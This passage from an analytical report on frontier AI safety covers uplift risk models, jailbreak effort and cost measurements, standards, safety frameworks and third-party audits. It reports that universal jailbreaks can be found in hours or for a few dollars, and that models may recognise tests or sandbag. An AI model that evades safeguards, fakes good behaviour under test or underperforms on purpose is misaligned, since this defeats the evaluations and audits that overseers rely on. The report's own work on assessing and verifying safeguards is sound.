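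Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from each success. The function *f*(*t*) is the distribution of the time *t* that novices are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that a novice who spends that long succeeds. The integral averages the chance of success over all the novices. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

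The safeguards enter through *p*(*t*). Let *p*₁ be the success curve with the unprotected assistant and *p*₂ the curve with the protected one. A novice who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests, and the effort curves supply *E*(*r*), the extra time spent evading safeguards. The model then assumes that

*p*₂(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₁(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers from an assistant and makes five requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards for all 100 requests adds 40 days, the total rises to 60. The novice can still succeed, but anyone unwilling to spend 60 days will give up.

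Clymer and colleagues deliberately keep this treatment simple. They assume that attempts occur at a fixed yearly rate and do not affect one another, and that the assistant changes risk only by changing how long attempts take. They accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose each one so that it overstates the risk.

### An illustrative calculation

A still simpler version shows how the conclusion depends on persistence. It uses invented numbers and divides novices into two groups, whereas the full model delays everyone's progress. Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year. On average, 0.1 succeed without an AI model, or one every ten years, and 1.0 succeed with an unprotected model. The developer's threshold is a rise of 0.2 successes a year above the level without AI.

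Now suppose the safeguards are difficult enough to bypass that only 15% of novices persist until they get the model's full help. The other 85% give up and fall back to the baseline. The expected number of successes is 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235, which is 0.135 above the baseline.

| Situation | Expected successes a year | Rise above baseline | Within the 0.2 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 0.1 | None | Yes |
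| Unprotected model | 1.0 | 0.9 | No |
| Safeguards, 15% persist | 0.235 | 0.135 | Yes |
| Safeguards, 50% persist | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |

The safety claim holds if 15% persist and fails if 50% do. The limit is about 22%, because the rise is 0.9 times the share who persist.

A red team cannot measure that share. It can establish that evading the safeguards takes 40 days, but not how many would-be attackers would spend 40 days on it. In the full model, threat experts estimate this, though they have mostly never met the people whose persistence they are judging. The same test result could therefore support or refute the claim, depending on their estimate. The claim also depends on the other inputs. If there were 2,000 attempts a year instead of 1,000, the rise with 15% persisting would double to 0.27, and the claim would fail even though the safeguards were just as strong.

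### Keeping the claim true after release

Safeguards can become less effective after release even if the developer changes nothing, because far more people are looking for weaknesses and can share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore give their hypothetical developer three policies. It releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold. It keeps the red team working for as long as the assistant is available. If it predicts from an evaluation that risk will exceed the threshold, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access. The company sets these policies for itself, separately from any legal duty to monitor a product on the market.

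To test whether responding within a month is fast enough, a simulation assumes that a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the assistant then behaves as if it had no safeguards. With the example settings, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because even novices who are partway through an attempt still have a lot to do, so a developer that reacts within one month stays below it.

That result depends on the harm being slow. Clymer and colleagues recognise that a month is much too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and they leave fast threats as an open problem. Their example fits a novice trying to make a biological weapon much better than it fits Astra, because a model that can attack well-protected computers without human guidance may leave its developer only hours to respond.

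The policies also assume that the developer still controls the model. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy and switch off its protections, and the company cannot fix or withdraw those copies. AISI has found these open-weight systems much harder to defend.

### How much rests on expert judgement

Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with "highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. That seems right for organising an argument, since a developer using the model has to state how many attackers it expects and how easily they give up. There is much less reason to trust a result just below the threshold, such as the 0.135 in the example.

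The structure of the safety case makes its weak points easy to find. The case lists several concrete facts about hiring, pay and access to support its claim that the red team is competent, and a reviewer could check these against company records. It lists only "expert assessment" to support its claims that the requests are representative and that the experts have estimated the model's inputs cautiously. To check those claims, a reviewer would have to question the experts or find others who disagree with them.

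A developer writing this case today would also need newer evidence that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues' argument depends on this, and one of their reasons for believing it was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. In December 2025, AISI noted research showing that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. This doesn't undo the argument, because Clymer and colleagues also doubted that a model would have hidden goals that led it to help novices cause harm.

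A developer that chooses the most pessimistic value for every uncertain input may find that no useful product passes. Clymer and colleagues worry that such evaluations would be "crying wolf", and they regard reliable but less conservative methods as an important area for research.

### How much effort attackers need in practice

Published measurements cover only the first part of this argument, the effort needed to defeat the safeguards. The best-known figures come from AISI's December 2025 *Trends Report*, which compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks performed similarly.

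The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That is a generous reading of a comparison between two systems in one heavily defended field. The expert also defeated the first system with a publicly known weakness but needed a new one for the second, so part of the difference comes from having to discover a weakness instead of looking one up.

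Progress elsewhere has been slower. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes tests of general weaknesses from tests of protections in a single field, and this gap shows why a developer needs both. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, and attributed the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort companies put into them.

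Seven hours is less than one working day for an expert. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer, but it did not measure how much longer, which the uplift model depends on. A seven-hour delay would matter little to a novice prepared to spend months on an attack. On the other hand, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the test does not measure whether its answers are accurate or usable by a novice.

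AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions, but its list of publications included no second one by late November 2026. In February 2026, it announced that it had automated the discovery of universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. When software can find jailbreaks, the number of hours experts need to find them becomes a less reliable measure of a system's protection.

Safeguards can also be measured by how much money it takes to break them. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compared four models by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's automated tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

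| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all fields tested, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, estimated above $14,000 |

An attacker can choose among these models, so strong safeguards on the best-protected one offer limited protection if a model with weaker safeguards is capable enough for the job. Even the $14,000 figure offers limited reassurance, because the novices in Clymer and colleagues' example have up to $30,000, and some of them could afford to keep searching beyond that point.

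FAR.AI stresses that finding no jailbreak is "not a certificate of safety". It deliberately left out some attacks, and its main figures are based on an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is correct, AISI broke a model that had withstood FAR.AI's attacks, and someone who read only the leaderboard would not have known that it could be broken.

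### How evaluations give false reassurance

Capability evaluations and safeguard evaluations both make a system look safer than it is when the testers are not skilled enough. Weak elicitation in a capability evaluation makes a dangerous model look incapable, and AISI acknowledges that its own tests may generally underestimate what models can do. Similarly, a weak red team makes poor protections look strong in a safeguard evaluation. In a propensity evaluation, even skilled testers can get a false result if the model recognises the test.

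Safeguard evaluations can also mislead if the developer tests a configuration that differs from the one customers use, or chooses requests that miss the help an attacker would want. In November 2026, AISI published a case study on how the selection of attacks can distort evaluations of the monitors that watch AI systems, and so undermine claims that those monitors are reliable. A single success is also weaker evidence in a safeguard evaluation than in a capability evaluation. One jailbreak shows only that someone can defeat the safeguards, which is true of nearly every system. The developer still has to show that defeating them is too difficult or expensive for the attackers it is worried about.

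The errors also combine, because the uplift model uses the capability results as an input. If testers underestimate the unprotected model's capabilities, they also underestimate how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. Suppose both estimates in the illustrative calculation were half the true values, so that the unprotected model would lead to 2.0 successes a year instead of 1.0, and 30% of novices would persist instead of 15%. The true rise would be 0.30 × (2.0 − 0.1) = 0.57 successes a year, more than four times the developer's figure of 0.135 and nearly three times the threshold.

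## What standards supply

The calculation about novice attackers used an invented threshold of 0.2 extra successes a year. Someone has to decide how much added risk is acceptable, so no red team could have found the right figure by testing. A standard records such decisions. It specifies what evidence a developer must have, how testers should gather it, or what result is good enough, but it doesn't produce evidence about any model.

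Laws usually leave these details out. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, use fairness to show how a legal requirement leads to a certificate. A law might require AI systems to be fair. A standard then defines what fairness requires of a system, a procedure sets out how to assess the system, tools take the measurements, and a certifier confirms that the system passed. Agarwal and Nene warn that when a law omits the methods and benchmarks, assessors may evaluate systems inconsistently.

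### Management systems, test methods and thresholds

A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs itself. ISO/IEC 42001, the first such standard for AI, requires an organisation, among other things, to audit its own AI management system at planned intervals. A certificate shows that the organisation has the required procedures and follows them, but not what any model can do. A certified company could still release a dangerous model if it had assessed the risk and accepted it under its own criteria.

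A test-method standard specifies how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for example, specifies how to assess how well a machine-learning system sorts items into categories. Conformity shows that the tester followed the prescribed method, so others can compare the score with scores from the same method. A system can still score badly when the tester follows the method correctly. The standard also doesn't address newer problems, such as how to count attempts in which a model cheats, a problem METR faced with GPT-5.6 Sol.

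A performance threshold specifies which result is good enough or which one triggers extra precautions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, includes one for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, after proper elicitation, it can solve challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours, with 50% reliability. Before building such a model, the hypothetical developer must have security that would stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the developer must check the identity of anyone who wants its advanced cyber abilities. A result below eight hours shows that the measured ability fell short of the threshold, but not that the threshold itself is safe. METR also cautions that the precautions may not be sufficient.

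A threshold also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. Under its usual scoring rule, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Those figures are for software tasks, but suppose a cyber test produced the same ones. A standard that used the best estimate would treat the model as over the eight-hour threshold. A standard that required the developer to rule out an eight-hour ability would do the same, because the interval extends well past eight. But a standard that required proof that the model had crossed the threshold would not, because the interval starts at five.

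### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Standards are generally voluntary, but the European Union gives a special legal effect to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support EU laws. Two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, have a joint committee on AI and are responsible for writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

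According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard has this effect only after the Commission has confirmed that it accurately reflects the AI Act and cited it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Companies that follow the standard then benefit from a presumption of conformity, so authorities must start by assuming that they meet the corresponding legal requirements. A company can comply in another way, but it has to make its case without the presumption.

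In its request to the standards bodies, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A standard on record-keeping, for example, would not help a provider show that its system is accurate.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. EN 18286 specifies a quality management system for providers of AI systems, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. As the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains, providers that implement the standard are presumed to conform with Article 17, the AI Act's quality management requirement.

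EN 18286 covers Article 17 of the Act, which concerns the provider's procedures. The requirements for AI systems themselves, such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, are in other articles, and EN 18286 gives no presumption that a system meets them. The claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the standard "changes everything" is therefore an overstatement. CEN and CENELEC are writing further standards on subjects that include risk management, logging and cybersecurity.

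### Late standards and postponed rules

Those further standards have taken longer than planned. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that the measures also cut the number of stages before publication. According to CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

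The standards were meant to support the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. National authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity were also late.

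Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the rules will apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to AI safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The law already contained the requirements, but legislators were unwilling to apply them until companies had a practical way to show compliance.

The committees have also been criticised for how they work. A presumption of conformity gives the people who draft a standard considerable influence over what a law means in practice. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, called for more openness about how these standards are drafted. It also records that a complainant had earlier pressed the Commission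 about the committee's transparency rules and its mix of experts.

The Commission has proposed wider changes to European standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the changes would reduce the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. They would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", a fallback for when standards are not ready, and strengthen the duty to involve small firms, academics and civil society. Involving more people may make the four-year average harder to achieve. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

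### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

EN 18286 and its companion standards apply to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The AI Act puts the most capable general models in a separate category, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and gives their providers extra safety and security duties. The main guide to meeting those duties is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed.

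Signing the Code is voluntary. Article 55 of the AI Act allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The Code protects providers less than such a standard would because, by its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance and creates no presumption of conformity.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025. Article 55 requires such a company to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with those in the Code, so the Code serves as a reference point even for companies that have rejected it. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises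 providers of general-purpose models.

The Code's safety and security chapter asks signatories to write a safety framework and follow it throughout a model's life. METR's template shows what this might involve. The hypothetical developer always assesses four risks:

- large-scale cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation of large groups or important decision-makers

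The developer runs lighter tests during development, for instance whenever the effective computing power used in training doubles. It runs a full assessment before release and, for its most capable models on the market, repeats it at least every six months, with some exceptions. It gives outside evaluators access to versions with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. It writes a report on each model's risks and mitigations, and reports serious incidents by deadlines that depend on their severity.

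The Code is much less specific about how much risk is too much. Its Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. But signatories choose where the tiers begin, and METR says the Code does not prescribe METR's eight-hour tier. Another developer could set the line at 40 hours and still have a measurable tier. The AI Office could question that choice, but Measure 4.1 sets no numerical threshold for it to enforce.

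The Code's requirements for how a company organises itself also need interpretation. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, analyses Commitment 8, which concerns who manages systemic risk inside a company. Providers must allocate four responsibilities (risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance) and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

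DG CNECT's report examines the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules. It then draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into a detailed checklist. An assessor could use the checklist to find out whether somebody at the company is responsible for a particular risk, but would find it harder to judge whether that person manages the risk well.

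### Safety frameworks as standards companies write for themselves

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted how many of twelve safety frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, contained each of nine elements as of December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 |
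| A policy for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation in evaluations | 7 |

Full elicitation is the least common element, although capability thresholds depend on it. Magic's and xAI's frameworks set thresholds without committing to full elicitation. METR also found that both rely unusually heavily on benchmark scores. This combination is a problem because weak elicitation lowers those scores.

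The counts also do not show differences in wording. On biological weapons, the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined rates a model High if it gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks whether the model's help adds expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a baseline that excludes generative AI. Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds.

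None of these definitions specifies how much help is too much. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI assistance multiplied novices' chance of success on a typical task by an estimated 1.4. One developer could call that increase meaningful and another could dismiss it, and both could defend their reading. Microsoft's framework deliberately uses qualitative thresholds to allow flexibility while people are still learning how to assess frontier risks. That flexibility also makes it difficult for an outsider to show that a developer has crossed its own threshold.

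California's Senate Bill 53 gives these frameworks some legal force by requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Each developer must describe its thresholds for identifying catastrophic risk, but it sets those thresholds itself. A developer with a strict framework could therefore break the law by doing something that a competitor's looser framework allows. This gives companies a reason to promise less, and because all twelve frameworks provide for updates, companies can also change their existing promises.

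### Shared guidance for evaluators and developers

Government institutes have begun to write guidance that doesn't depend on any one company. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice guidance in July 2026. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and complements AI 800-2 from NIST, the American standards agency.

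The guidance covers how to define an evaluation's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, improve elicitation over repeated attempts, keep logs and find faults in the test. It also covers how to make results comparable, which depends on both the settings used to run the model and the criteria for scoring its answers. These topics correspond to several problems that have distorted frontier evaluations, such as AISI's token cap and METR's trouble with cheating. The guidance resembles a test-method standard, but it has no legal force and evaluators can depart from it.

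Members of the network also published papers on questions they consider open. Singapore's institute examined how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. Canada's argued that evaluators should share as much as possible about their methods, while withholding details that would help attackers or end up in training data. France's recommended that evaluators with limited resources first establish which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. This advice is also useful for standards, since requiring a test that could never change a decision would only add paperwork.

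In October 2026, AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, a post setting out its view of the challenges facing frontier AI organisations and the technical practices they most urgently need. The post also described how AISI would work with industry and others to develop those practices, which suggests that at least some of them had no agreed version yet.

### Setting standards while the methods are immature

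Some people in the field worry that early standards would lock in poor methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes the science of measuring AI safety as "still relatively immature", and the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* presents its account of industry practice as a snapshot of a fast-moving science. The Forum's members have an interest in avoiding strict rules, but independent evaluators have found much the same. If a standard had fixed AISI's token cap, for example, evaluators who followed it would have underestimated GPT-5.5.

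Standards take a long time to write, which makes this problem worse. The Commission hopes a standard will take four years. In that time, the length of cyber task that models can complete would increase 64-fold even at the slower of AISI's two estimated growth rates, a doubling every eight months. The presumption of conformity would then oblige authorities to give weight to a method that evaluators might already have abandoned.

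Waiting to set standards also has drawbacks. Without an agreed standard, a critic who thinks Astra's refusal rate is too low can cite nothing firmer than OpenAI's own framework. A lack of standards can also delay legal duties, as the postponement of the high-risk rules shows. Meanwhile, developers are releasing models based on thresholds they chose themselves, so in practice, if there is no early public standard, a private one is usually used instead.

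The worry about locking in poor methods applies most to detailed test methods and numerical thresholds, and much less to requirements that testers record and disclose what they did. A standard could require every evaluation report to state the token budget, the elicitation effort, the number of attempts, how cheating was treated and the uncertainty in the result. These requirements would remain useful as models improved, and they would have let readers see how AISI's token cap affected its results. Regulators could start with these disclosure requirements and give numerical thresholds a short expiry date.

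The Code of Practice requires a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which it defines as one that goes beyond best practice, so that the requirement can move with the field. But someone has to establish what the state of the art is at a given moment, and a developer can dispute the answer. The network's guidance will help with methods. For example, an auditor could use it to criticise a developer for making only one attempt at elicitation. But if the developer then elicited the model's capabilities properly and declared the remaining risk acceptable, the auditor would often have only the developer's own threshold to judge that claim by.

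## How third-party audits verify a developer's claims

Many safety claims are about what a company did, and testing its model cannot settle them. Suppose a developer claims that it ran every safety test in its framework before releasing a model. An outside evaluator who reran the tests and got the same scores still would not know when the developer first ran them, whether it left out bad results, or whether a manager approved the release before the results came in. To find out, an auditor would have to read the logs and approval records and talk to the people involved.

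A third-party auditor has to conclude whether a developer's claim is true or whether the company meets stated criteria, such as a law or its own safety framework, whereas an evaluator can stop at a measurement. An investigation, such as METR's into the Hugging Face break-in, also differs from an audit because it starts from an event instead of a claim.

### The stages of an audit

Outside assessors currently work under contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and developers can influence what the assessors examine and publish. Brundage and colleagues want a standard process instead. The claim about testing before release shows how that process might work.

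The auditor and the developer first agree on the audit's scope (the risks, systems and period it covers) and the criteria for judging them. Brundage and colleagues would include four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not cover the last of these. If the scope covers only the flagship model, the audit will miss a version that the developer released in a hurry for one large customer.

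The auditor needs access to the test logs, the release checklist, the approval records and the model itself, with and without safeguards. Companies have good reasons to protect this material, so Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" reads confidential documents under controlled conditions and takes no part in decisions that the information could influence. The auditor's tests need protection too, because a company that could watch them might train its next model to pass. Anthropic and AISI have tried software that protects both the company's material and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems outside normal use. If a company withholds information without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as auditors in other fields do.

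The auditor then tests the claim by rerunning some of the developer's evaluations, comparing the dates in the logs with the date of approval, and asking staff in several departments how the decision was made in practice. The auditor also checks that the model in the test records is the one customers received.

Auditors usually examine only a sample of records, which limits what they can conclude. Suppose a company approved 100 releases and updates in a year and broke its own rules in five of them. An auditor who picks ten at random has about a 42% chance of finding at least one violation. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to examine 45. These figures don't apply if the company picks the cases, because it can leave out the five violations.

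The developer sees the findings before publication and can correct factual errors. It can often fix the underlying problems too, which is why Brundage and colleagues mostly use favourable conclusions as their examples. Early fixes are good for safety, but they can make the final report misleading. If the developer skipped a test and ran it only after the auditor noticed, the report needs to include both facts, because the original claim was false.

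The auditor's report sets out the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and any recommendations. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full version. The public gets a summary or a redacted copy.

An audit's conclusions also have to expire, because the finding that a developer tested one model before release is weak evidence about the next release. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them changes, for example when the developer replaces a classifier. They would also check things that change quickly more often. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and individual decisions after major training runs, releases and incidents. Software would monitor the public product's behaviour continuously.

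### What auditors take on trust at each assurance level

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, so Brundage and colleagues devised the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At each higher level, auditors see more for themselves and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Can the audit exclude deception? | Rough cost |
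|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | No | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, plus logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | No, but it can expose negligence and selective reporting | $1 million or more |
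| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and relevant staff | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Mostly, but it could miss very sophisticated schemes | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the hardware | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks | Yes, within that limit | Several million dollars a year |

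In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor could still have missed an ability that takes skilled elicitation to reveal, or a second model that the company never mentioned. Under the standards of some other industries, this would not count as an audit.

Even so, Brundage and colleagues place the best practice they found, as of December 2025, at this lowest level. One of their examples is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR staff contributed to the paper, so its judgement of METR's work isn't fully independent, though the low rating does little to promote METR.

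Verifying the claim about testing before release needs an AAL-2 audit. At AAL-1, the auditor would mostly rely on the company's own account of its release process. At AAL-2, the auditor would check that account against the records and reproduce some of the results. Access to the model's internal workings would also help the auditor investigate sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 audits could be ready by mid-2026 if the industry invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets.

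The access that OpenAI later promised METR and three other organisations is close to what AAL-2 requires. But METR's assessments concern one large training run, whereas an AAL-2 audit would also look at the company's wider practices.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are for outsiders who suspect that a company may be hiding something. One method is compute accounting, which tracks how a developer uses its computing hardware. If a company's chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and its disclosed projects account for 85, the auditor would have to find out whether the other 15 were idle time or an undisclosed training run. At AAL-4, auditors would also take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, and insiders could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues took these ideas partly from arms control and suggest that such audits might one day verify a safety agreement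 between the United States and China.

In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" judged AI Assurance Level 3 (AAL-3) to be very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. It estimated that heavy investment might make AAL-3 possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but marked both dates as uncertain. For now, it recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Any favourable audit report a developer can obtain today therefore rests on the assumption that the developer did not set out to deceive its auditor. Customers who worry mainly about carelessness can still learn a lot from such a report, but it will do little to reassure those who doubt the developer's honesty.

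### Compliance reviews and adequacy reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its safety framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risks. Even a thorough compliance review therefore does not establish that the framework is adequate. The paper prefers the word "review" because "audit" tends to imply a more formal process, a higher level of assurance and, for compliance work, a legal duty.

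Suppose one developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can solve cyber challenges that take an expert eight hours, and another developer's framework sets the threshold at 40 hours. Both release a model that can solve 20-hour challenges, and neither adds the safeguards. The first developer fails its compliance review and the second passes, although the two models are equally dangerous. Finding that 40 hours was too high would take an adequacy review.

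Compliance is easier to check because the reviewer can turn the framework into a list of controls. If a framework promises a full risk assessment before every release, the reviewer can check whether a written assessment exists, predates the release, covers every risk in the framework and is signed by the right person. Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence for such checks into four types. *Structural* information, such as an organisation chart, shows who is supposed to approve a release. *Procedural* information, such as internal reports and system documentation, shows how the company implements its policy. *Operational* information, often from interviews, shows whether staff follow the procedure. *Technical* information includes the systems and code.

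An independent review announced by a company may be very thorough or very slight. In the minimal version that Homewood and colleagues describe, one of the Big Four accounting firms looks only at structural information. The company acknowledges that the review took place but does not delay releases or development, whatever the reviewer finds. In the comprehensive version, accountants and subject experts carry out a review every 12 months using all four types of evidence. The company publishes a summary and holds back certain releases or development work until it complies in key areas.

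Studies from other fields suggest that compliance reviews may help. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees performed better when they expected an audit and that staff may tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management. But they acknowledge that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer and that a mistaken review could create a false sense of security. By May 2025, Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

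These reviews work only if a framework's commitments are specific enough for a reviewer to tell whether the developer has broken them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies not making commitments that their competitors have already made.

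All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. If a company commits only that it "may consider" a pause, a compliance reviewer could hardly find that it broke its commitment. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear justification. A reviewer who reads only the current version would miss such changes.

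Independent oversight inside the companies was also weak. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic, which scored 75%, was the only company to describe such a post in detail. External auditors will therefore often have no internal audit team's work to build on.

The scores measure whether a commitment appears in writing, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. A careless company with a long framework might therefore outscore a careful one with a short framework. The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the scoring study, and different criteria might have produced a different ranking. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the finding that matters most for auditors,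 about vague wording, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

### What Illinois and California require

Illinois is the first state to require independent compliance audits of large AI developers. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, also makes it the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on them (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

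The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire a third-party auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. One of these rules, which also takes effect on 1 January 2028, requires the developer to follow its own framework.

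The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

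The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details.

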